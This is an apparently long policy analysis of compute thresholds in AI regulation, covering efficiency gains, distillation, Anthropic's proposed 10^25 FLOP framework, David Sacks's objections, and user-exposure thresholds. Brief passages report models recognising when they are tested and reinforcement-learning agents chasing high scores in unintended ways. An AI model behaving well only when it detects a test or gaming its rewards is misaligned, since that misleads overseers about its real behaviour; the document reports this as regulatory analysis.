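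GPT-5 broke more visibly with the older pattern of scaling each main model 100-fold. Continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer. OpenAI hasn't published either model's figure, but its loss data are consistent with the estimate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that pretraining loss at OpenAI barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all the company's progress between them came from post-training. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the loss comparison somewhat.

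Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that the pause was temporary. Transformer reports an estimate that a 10^27 run would have needed at least 200,000 chips when OpenAI had about 500,000 and needed many of them to serve customers. Reasoning training was also a cheaper way to improve a model. Epoch AI's researchers expected pretraining to resume its growth with GPT-6. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute. His explanation doesn't show how much of the fall came from compute alone.

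A direct test would compare training compute with an independent measure of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides such a measure by placing models and tests on one scale, even when the models were run on different tests. The method does not assume that capability follows compute, so a correlation between the two would not simply reflect that assumption.

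Epoch AI's capabilities index suggests that progress comes from both more training compute and better use of it. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. If compute had grown at a steady rate throughout, compute alone could not explain the acceleration. But developers were also moving compute into reasoning training, so the timing doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

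### Compute that the count leaves out

Epoch AI also points out that a model can benefit from compute used on a different model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of its teacher's compute to train. If a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a student with 3 × 10^25, a law with a 10^26 threshold that counts only the student's own training would not cover the student, even though much of its ability came from a run above the threshold.

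Developers can also use one model to write training text for another, or build a separate reward model to grade a model's answers during reasoning training. Writing this synthetic text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. The EU counts compute used to write synthetic text, but the US executive order did not. Epoch AI knows of no compute rule that counts the compute used to build reward models.

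A regulator could fix some of this by counting more of the compute that goes into a model. But a total that includes every teacher model, grader and text generator is harder to calculate, and the developer has to decide how to divide a teacher model's compute among its student models. Epoch AI also points out that researchers don't know how much each kind of compute contributes to capability or how the kinds interact, so a more inclusive total might not predict capability any better.

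The remaining problem Epoch AI raises is that capabilities can improve after training. A developer can connect a model to a web browser, a code editor and other software, and the combination can do things that the model alone cannot. Anthropic's Claude Code does this for programming. The same model can also perform better with more compute when it is used, for instance to reason for longer or to make many attempts and select the best.

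Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training on one. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore need about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP to produce each token. If a customer had it make 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, it would use about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly one part in 470,000 of its training compute. That is a lot of help for one problem, but no compute threshold would include it because the thresholds count only training.

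Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability which normally requires 10^26 FLOP of training might require only 10^24 if the model uses enough compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and there are surely limits to how far inference compute can replace training. For example, making a thousand attempts helps most when someone can recognise the right answer, and doesn't help if the model never finds it.

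In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds more broadly. According to Ansari, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that risk doesn't always rise with compute, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people use it. She also expected thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler accept that Hooker identifies relevant challenges, but reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. An unstable relationship is tolerable if the threshold only selects models for examination and the most capable models still tend to use a lot of compute.

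The critics mostly agree with the defenders on that narrower claim. Ansari considers compute a useful pre-screen, but calls the idea that it determines capability false at the frontier. Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep appearing among those with the largest compute budgets, and reasoning training depends on a strong pretrained model. Heim and Koessler limited their strongest claim to models with the same architecture and training algorithm. More compute reliably gives a better model when a developer's methods stay the same, but a legal threshold applies to developers who use different methods, and those methods change from year to year.

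### The Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan published his reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. The models below the threshold included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability.

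He concluded that compute is a poorer guide to the pace of frontier AI progress than people had expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also concluded that progress could accelerate without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. He still considers compute an important foundation of AI development, but he wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single runs.

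McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside regulation. IT之家 reports no compute figure for the models in that incident, so readers can't check the claim. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

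The statement is somewhat credible because it is partly against Anthropic's interest. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a lower threshold would cover more Claude models and might affect Anthropic more than most developers. Publishing the information also hurts Anthropic competitively. But claiming to get more from less compute is good advertising, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim.

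Anthropic didn't name the models it meant, give a total for any of them or fully explain its accounting. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification that the totals include post-training. That rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic counted only pretraining and left out a large amount of reasoning training. It leaves open whether the company counted teacher models, synthetic text or reward models. A Claude model that learned from a larger one could be above or below 10^26 depending on the counting method.

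The word "most" also means that the strongest models could be above the threshold. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN with a guess that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thought several earlier Opus models were probably below it. If he is right, the American threshold still covers Anthropic's largest models but misses several earlier Opus models, some of which were at the frontier when they came out.

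The defenders' reply is stronger for rules that cover whole companies than for rules that cover individual models. California's law covers a developer that has trained even one model above 10^26, so Anthropic would remain covered if Nesov's guess is right. But it wouldn't have to report critical incidents involving its models below that threshold, and the same is true of the version of Heron trained at 9 × 10^25. The EU would still presume that any Claude model between 10^25 and 10^26 has high impact capabilities.

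backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to build something dangerous. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If only models like Fable have them, and Fable needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a large cluster is still necessary for now. Both figures a regulator would most want to know are guesses.

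### More capability and more danger

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect danger to rise with capability. Many abilities have both good and bad uses, so a model that is better at finding security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. People will also use a more capable model more widely and rely on it for more important work, so its mistakes will do more harm.

Both reasons concern general-purpose models. A hypothetical biology model might have 2 billion parameters and be trained on 1 trillion tokens of genetic sequences. By the formula, its training would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/8,000 of the American threshold. It couldn't write an email and would score close to zero on a general capability index. But if it could predict how changes to a virus affect the immune system's ability to recognise it, it would be useful to a vaccine designer and might also be useful to a skilled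 person planning a biological attack. The small model could then add more to the risk of such an attack, which is rare but severe, than a chatbot far above the threshold.

It is hard to say how much danger the model adds, because it produces only predictions, and an attacker would still need a laboratory, materials and expertise. The example still contradicts the argument at two points, because neither training compute nor general capability would indicate the danger.

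Heim and Koessler answer that their thresholds are for general-purpose models and that other regulation can partly deal with risky low-compute models. Executive Order 14110 instead set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. The invented model would have fallen below that threshold too. A regulator could lower the biological threshold to 10^22, but that would presumably catch many harmless models that predict protein shapes. Asking what a biology model's training data contained would be more direct.

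A model's danger depends on its safeguards as well as its capability. Suppose Heron's developer had offered it only to a few vetted customers, trained it to refuse help with attacks, assigned staff to monitor its agents and protected its parameters from theft. Heron would be as capable as before but much less dangerous. A model trained with a quarter of its compute could pose a greater risk if anyone could download it and remove its refusals, but Heron would still rank as more dangerous by compute.

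This objection is weaker than it may seem when the threshold is a filter that selects models for testing. Safeguards can fail if a user gets around the refusals or a thief copies the parameters, and the harm then depends largely on what the model can do. A regulator also can't know that Heron's safeguards are strong until someone has tested them, and the compute threshold prompts that test. The objection is stronger against a threshold that prohibits models, because the developer would then get no benefit from good safeguards.

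Some evidence even suggests that larger models behave better. IT之家 reports four Claude models' scores in Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The scores fell as the size of the pretrained model increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. This complicates the comparison, because a model that behaves well because it has detected a test could get the same score as one that always behaves well.

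Kaplan's larger worry is that a limit on pretraining compute alone could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning training. If the rewards are badly designed, an agent can learn to seek a high score in ways its developer never wanted. Two models with the same total compute could then differ considerably in how dangerous they are, and the smaller of two pretrained models could end up more dangerous.

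### Knowing the figure early and checking it

The claim that developers know a model's training compute before release is the strongest part of the case. Heron's developer knew the figure in January, five months before anyone could test the model.

The growth of post-training weakens this advantage a little. A developer might plan 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and tell the regulator, correctly under that plan, that the model will stay below the 10^26 threshold. If the pretrained model turns out well, the developer might spend another 2 × 10^25 on reasoning training. That would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and take the model over the threshold, perhaps a few weeks before release. When post-training added only 1%, this could happen only to models that were already very close to the threshold. A regulator can limit the problem by requiring an estimate for all planned training and an update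 when the plan changes. Compute used to run the model is different because it depends on what customers do after release.

Outsiders can check the figure if the developer publishes the numbers behind it. Anyone can repeat the calculation for Llama 3.1 405B because both numbers in the formula are public. Developers of closed models usually keep theirs secret. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After McCandlish's statement, he considered a figure about four times lower, which would move the models from well above the American threshold to somewhat below it.

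Training compute is hard to estimate from outside partly because chips can perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. By Nesov's figures, using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones makes older Nvidia chips twice as fast and the newer Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast. An observer who knows how many chips a developer used and for how long, but not the number format, could be wrong about the compute by a factor of two to four.

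Heim and Koessler think exact measurement methods matter little while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a twofold difference amounts to only six months of growth. That is reassuring for a model far from the threshold, but it doesn't help with the Opus models. Their better answer is that compute providers could verify a developer's usage without revealing its technical secrets. A provider has billing records and can see which chips were busy, which is much more information than Nesov had. If the developer owns its data centres, though, there is no separate company to ask, and a regulator would need the legal power to inspect the records itself.

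California may move partway towards this. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that recommendations released by the governor in November 2026 would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. These disclosures would help officials follow the research that McCandlish expects to speed up progress, but they would not show how much compute was used to train any particular model.

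## How a fixed compute line ages

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP dates from October 2023. In 2024, Heim and Koessler judged that it probably covered no existing model, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 covered several. The American threshold has not changed in three years, but two trends have changed which models it covers. Developers use more operations to train each model, so more models exceed the threshold, including some that are not considered advanced. They also use each operation more efficiently, so a model can reach a given capability while staying below the threshold.

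### More models above the threshold

According to Heim and Koessler, training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Two years of fourfold growth would move that range to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at about 10^27, within that range. But growth has probably been uneven, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26.

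Other developers reach each level of training compute later than the leader. If the leader now trains with 10^27 FLOP and its compute has grown fourfold a year, it passed 10^26 about 20 months ago and 10^25 about 40 months ago. A developer two years behind it exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 but not the American one of 10^26. After two more years of the same growth, that developer will exceed both, and the EU's threshold will cover everyone less than about 64 months behind the leader. It will then cover models five years behind the leader, which companies may be using for routine tasks such as sorting invoices.

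Cheaper chips also increase the number of models that cross the line. At the chip speed used earlier, 10^15 operations per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.8 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the run costs about $8 million. If the price halves, it costs about $4 million, and more firms can afford it. Heim and Koessler point out that a fall in price doesn't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

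### More capability below it

Better training methods do change what 10^25 FLOP can buy. If they improve efficiency by a factor of g each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

The table applies this to a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP, at two assumed rates of improvement.

| Years later | Threefold gain each year | Sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
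| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold, the gap between the American and EU thresholds, in about 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. Training Heron took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Two years later, a rival could match it with 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the slower rate, which no state law would cover, or with 5.6 × 10^24 at the faster rate, which would also fall below the EU's threshold.

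The true rate is hard to establish because researchers have to find equally capable models from different years and know the training compute of each, which is often secret. They also have to decide whether to count post-training methods, some of which add a lot of capability for little compute and so make the measured efficiency gain much larger if included. The two rates in the table are planning assumptions, and a regulator who picked the wrong one would be off by a factor of four after two years.

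The executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. A model that needed that much compute with the methods of the time would now take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at threefold yearly gains, or 4 × 10^23 at sixfold. Both figures are below the EU's threshold, which is lower than the order's.

A threshold may not need to fall as fast as efficiency rises. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit, because danger depends on more than capability. If hospitals learn to patch their networks within hours, a model that finds security flaws becomes less dangerous to them, and the threshold for that danger could stay where it is or even rise.

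### Whether to raise it or lower it

One trend seems to justify raising the threshold and the other lowering it. The right change depends on whether lawmakers are worried about the most advanced models or about any model that can do a certain amount of damage.

A model trained today with 10^25 FLOP uses a hundredth of the compute of a 10^27 model, so it is small compared with the leading models. But at threefold yearly efficiency gains, it is as capable as a 2024 model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have been near the top of what Heim and Koessler then called the frontier. At sixfold gains, it would have been well beyond that frontier. If such a model was worth examining in 2024, it is worth examining now, unless examiners have since found such models harmless or society has adapted to them.

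Heim and Koessler expect regulators to learn more about which large models are dangerous. Regulators impose duties on large models because they might be dangerous, and as regulators find out which ones are, they can raise the threshold to exempt the rest. Heim and Koessler also see an argument for raising it just to reduce the burden on small developers and overworked officials, but they say society would then be accepting more risk.

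Growing training budgets produce more false alarms only if the threshold was too cautious to begin with or the danger has since receded. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was dangerous in 2023, one trained with the same compute today is probably more capable, so the alarm is probably correct. As budgets grow, the regulator gets more alarms and needs more staff. Growing efficiency lets dangerous models fall below the threshold, however well it was chosen.

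The EU's AI Act can be read as supporting either a rising or a falling threshold. It defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced at any given time, in which case the threshold should rise with the frontier. But under Article 51(3), the Commission is to amend the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it if the aim is to track a fixed level of capability. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding, for the reason given above about cheap chips. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. This would keep the list of covered models short but exempt models more capable than some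 that the EU's threshold covered in 2024.

### Keeping the number current

The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, which is a rule it adopts under powers the AI Act already gives it. But the Act has no formula for the adjustment, as Ansari notes, so the threshold stays the same until officials decide to change it, and they have to defend raising or lowering it. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, a power that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts with the higher thresholds common in US bills. This can catch a model the threshold misses if the Commission knows about it. It may not, because only developers above the threshold have to come forward, a requirement that is part of what makes a compute threshold useful.

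California's legislature kept more control for itself. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them. If the department recommends a threshold in January and the legislature passes it that year to take effect the following January, the threshold will be a year old when it first applies and two years old when the next one replaces it. By then, efficiency will have improved 9-fold at the slower rate and 36-fold at the faster one.

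Heim and Koessler wanted officials to review the executive order's threshold at least every couple of months. If officials changed the number that often, efficiency would improve by only 20% to 35% between changes. But the rule could change several times before a long training run finished, and the developer might learn halfway through that the run needed a safety plan.

A regulator can also set the threshold low at the start and leave it unchanged. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about tenfold to allow for future improvements in post-training. Efficiency gains would use up a tenfold buffer in 2.1 or 1.3 years at the two rates above. Until then, the regulator would examine many models that turned out to be harmless.

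A threshold could also move automatically. Heim and Koessler describe one tied to the largest training run so far, or set at a tenth of it. The number of covered models then depends on how close other developers' training runs are to the largest one, and growth in everyone's budgets doesn't affect it. That keeps the regulator's workload fairly steady and avoids most arguments about whether a covered model is at the frontier.

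A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run does not track any particular level of danger. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, in two years it will be 1.6 × 10^28 and the threshold will be 1.6 × 10^27. If training efficiency also improves threefold each year, a developer could by then match today's best model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a fourteenth of the threshold. The new model would be exempt, whether or not anyone had learned to defend against the capabilities that make regulators want to examine today's model.

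A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run also makes each developer's duties depend on what its competitors do. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a rival at 5 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even though it had changed nothing. The regulator would also have to compel every leading developer to disclose the size of its largest run, because outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of four and would not be accurate enough.

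The remaining approach is to adjust for efficiency directly. "Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by the improvement in efficiency since some reference year:

effective compute = training compute × g^t

A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference year has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold each year, and 1.1 × 10^27 if it grows sixfold. A law with an effective compute threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cover the model only under the sixfold estimate, even though nobody disputes the number of operations used to train it. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than plain compute but much harder to measure.

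An industry-wide average rate wouldn't solve this, because some developers are more efficient than others. Using each company's own rate would require the company to reveal its training methods, or someone to test its models and work backwards from the scores. If the models are tested, the regulator may as well use the scores directly, and it no longer has a figure in advance.

### The proposal for a federal threshold of 10^25

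Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) recommends that US federal law cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected to the draft almost immediately. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for federal legislation. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown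 in AI Development* (2026) summarises the essay.

Sacks argues that the threshold is about 100 times below the compute of leading models, and that a rich laboratory can absorb the costs of safety rules more easily than a small competitor. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary sympathetic to him, also quotes his point that a startup fine-tuning an open-weight 10^25 model would presumably take on the full set of duties. "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious," he concludes, meaning that Anthropic is using the law to hold back its competitors.

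Sacks is right on his opening question if "frontier" means the largest current models, but probably wrong if it means the capabilities that worried people in 2024. The commentary's suggestion that a threshold of 10^27 would be enough to regulate the frontier companies is harder to defend, because that threshold would miss most of the Claude models released this year if Anthropic's account of its compute is accurate.

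The framework mostly addresses his point about small developers. It covers a developer only if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats that the rules should apply "only" to such companies. A startup with $20 million in revenue and a $30 million research budget is therefore exempt, whatever it trains or fine-tunes.

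Larger companies that fine-tune are less clearly exempt. California's definition, as reprinted by Counsel Stack, counts the compute from the original training run as well as any fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. On one reading, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model must count all the compute used to train it. The framework applies to companies that "develop" models above the threshold and has no rule for counting fine-tuning. A bank that spent $1 billion a year on AI research and fine-tuned a downloaded model might be covered, and Sacks mentioned enterprises as well as startups in his complaint. Congress could settle this by counting only the compute a company used itself, but that would also exempt a company that made a downloaded model much more dangerous with a little extra training.

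His word "eventually" is also partly justified. The framework adjusts the $500 million limit for inflation, but AI revenue can grow much faster than prices. A company that earns $70 million from AI now and doubles that every year would pass the limit in about three years.

It is also less certain that the draft bill contains the size condition. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the size condition to the framework and doesn't list it among the bill's terms. If the bill leaves it out, Sacks's objection applies in full. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety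 bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised changes, but the four criticisms Cimino answered concerned other parts of the bill.

Most of those criticisms came from people who thought the bill too weak. A developer that exceeded the compute threshold would have to test its models, publish the results and accept outside evaluation. To block a model, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge of a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California defines as catastrophic. So the low compute threshold would not by itself keep a model off the market, and a false alarm would cost a company with $500 million in revenue relatively little. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the rival proposal in the House.

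The FRONTIER Act keeps the compute threshold at 10^26 but has no size condition for its basic duties, which *Congress moves at tech pace* lists as transparency reports and incident reports. The two proposals would treat these four imaginary developers quite differently:

| Developer | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million AI revenue, $30 million yearly AI spending; fine-tunes a 2 × 10^25 model | Not covered | Not covered |
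| $20 million AI revenue, $200 million yearly AI spending; trains a 2 × 10^26 model | Not covered | Basic duties |
| $600 million AI revenue; trains a 3 × 10^25 model | Covered | Not covered |
| No revenue, $2 billion yearly AI spending; trains a 3 × 10^26 model | Covered | Basic duties |

Small developers do better under Anthropic's framework than under the bill with the higher threshold, though Sacks's argument would suggest the opposite. The second row is the worrying one because that startup has trained a model as large as Heron and has no obligations to the government.

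Efficiency makes such cases more likely. At threefold yearly gains, a startup could match Heron after two years with 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $18 million at $3 per chip-hour. The startup would exceed the framework's compute threshold but fall far below both of its financial thresholds. Those financial thresholds exempt small developers on the assumption that dangerous models are expensive, and efficiency gains make that assumption outdated just as they do the compute threshold. Anthropic's framework acknowledges part of the problem. It would have a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and it suggests that a capability threshold may make sense if the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

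## Exposure as a trigger: users, customers and revenue

The revenue limits in Anthropic's framework and the state laws exempt small companies, but they also give a rough idea of how widely people use a developer's models. Exposure is the number of people or systems that a model can affect. A translation app with 100 million users has high exposure even if it never hurts anyone. A model that can plan a cyberattack has almost none while it sits unused on its developer's servers. Exposure is therefore different from both harm and capability. It is one factor in a product:

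expected harm = people exposed × chance of harm per person × severity of the harm

An exposure threshold is based only on how many people use a system. It is most useful for harms that are rare for any one user. If a chatbot injures one user in 10 million each year, a company with a million users should expect one injury per decade and might never notice a problem. With 800 million users, it should expect 80 a year. The risk of deliberate attacks is less closely tied to the number of users, because someone who wants help with a biological attack needs only one account.

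### Three thresholds in law

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act uses a figure of 10,000 registered business users as a proxy for a model's impact on the EU market. Each business may build its own products on the model, so a fault in the model could spread to all of those products. The annex also lists registered end users, but Bommasani and colleagues give no figure for them.

The Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, as a proxy for a service's influence on society. The threshold applies to online platforms and search engines, not to AI models as such.

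The $500 million revenue threshold in the US state laws is mainly a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of users. A company that charges $240 a year reaches $500 million with 2.1 million subscribers, while one that earns $1 a year per user from advertising needs 500 million users.

Three invented products show how differently the thresholds can work. The table applies the platform threshold to AI products for comparison.

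| Product | Monthly users in the EU | Business customers | Annual revenue | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free homework helper | 50 million | 200 | $40 million | 45 million users |
| Contract-drafting tool | 90,000 | 12,000 | $300 million | 10,000 business users |
| Loan-scoring model | 8,000 | 400 | $700 million | $500 million revenue |

Each product crosses a different threshold and stays below the other two. Suppose also that the 400 banks using the loan-scoring model assess 60 million applicants a year. The model then affects more people than the homework helper has users, but none of the three measures includes the applicants, because they never open the software. Bommasani and colleagues point out that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, and cite employment, housing and criminal justice as areas where a model's decisions can change someone's life.

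### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI has published one of the few measurements that combine exposure with a specific danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies this by about 800 million weekly users:

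0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

This figure shows that a very large number of people may be in danger while using a single product. If one in 1,000 of them got a reply that made things worse, that would be 1,200 people a week. A regulator therefore has good reason to examine how the model responds, even though the percentage is tiny.

The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some of the 800 million users would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, and some presumably turned to ChatGPT for help. To estimate its effect, researchers would need a comparison group. If 0.10% of similar people who don't use ChatGPT showed the same signs in a week, the difference would be 400,000 people. Even that difference could arise without ChatGPT harming anyone, if people in distress are more likely to start using it.

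The 1.2 million may also include many false alarms. OpenAI compares its detection system to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 800,000 users show signs of suicidal planning and the system detects 80% of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flags just 0.07% of everyone else, or about 560,000 people, it would flag 1.2 million in total, but only 53% of them would show such signs. OpenAI describes its percentages as initial estimates that may change materially as its methods improve.

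Multiplying the 1.2 million figure by the failure rate in OpenAI's tests also wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how many people get an inadequate reply each week. In more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

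OpenAI estimates that its update reduced inadequate replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If the estimate is right, the product became considerably safer while its exposure stayed the same, so a threshold based on the number of users would treat both versions the same way. Such a threshold can help a regulator decide which products to examine, but not whether a product is safe enough, which requires other evidence.

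### How little outsiders know about use

Most developers publish much less than this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information about their main models. The companies averaged 25% for usage data and 29% for downstream impact, which includes who uses a model and which products depend on it. IBM and Writer did well in both areas, which raised the averages. None of the 13 provided detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

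The average for downstream impact was 15% in the 2024 edition, but the increase since then doesn't necessarily mean that companies have become more open, because Wan and colleagues replaced all but one of the questions about impact. The average score across all topics fell from 58 to 41 out of 100, although stricter questions may explain some of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

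The index measures what companies disclose, which can be much less than they know. A company that runs its model on its own servers can count accounts and requests, so a regulator with the power to demand those numbers could get them. Counting users is harder when a developer sells through other businesses. IBM and Writer say they lack information from the companies that deploy their models about how, and how much, people use them. Such a developer might know that it has 300 business customers without knowing that those customers serve 20 million people.

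Usage is hardest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Five of the 13 companies in the index had released the weights of their main models. Two of these, Alibaba and DeepSeek, scored zero for both usage data and impact. IBM also releases its weights, so openness alone doesn't explain the two companies' zero scores.

Download counts are a poor substitute for the number of users. A hospital group might download a model once and use it to sort messages from 2 million patients. A software company's automated testing system might download the same file 5,000 times in a night without anyone using the model. Counts of registered business users and revenue don't help either, because someone who downloads a free model doesn't have to register or pay the developer. An open-weight model could therefore run in 10,000 companies while its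 developer's records showed neither.

Bommasani and colleagues recognise that developers may not have this information and suggest governments may need other ways to monitor the market. For example, cloud companies could report how many requests they process for each open-weight model, and statistical agencies could ask businesses which models they use. These counts would still miss people who run a model on their own hardware and don't want anyone to know.

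### Regulating the developer instead of the model

A government can avoid counting each model's users by choosing which companies to regulate instead of which models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, whatever models they are working on. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

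Their argument begins with dangers that don't come from any one model's properties. A company might fail to protect a powerful training method from foreign spies, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than separately. For example, a highly capable agent might lack the knowledge to make biological weapons while a weaker model has it. A rule applied to each model separately could miss the danger of combining them.

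Regulating companies would also avoid arguments over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found in any of their systems, and report again before any major decision that couldn't wait.

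They compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. A manufacturer's later actions usually can't make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

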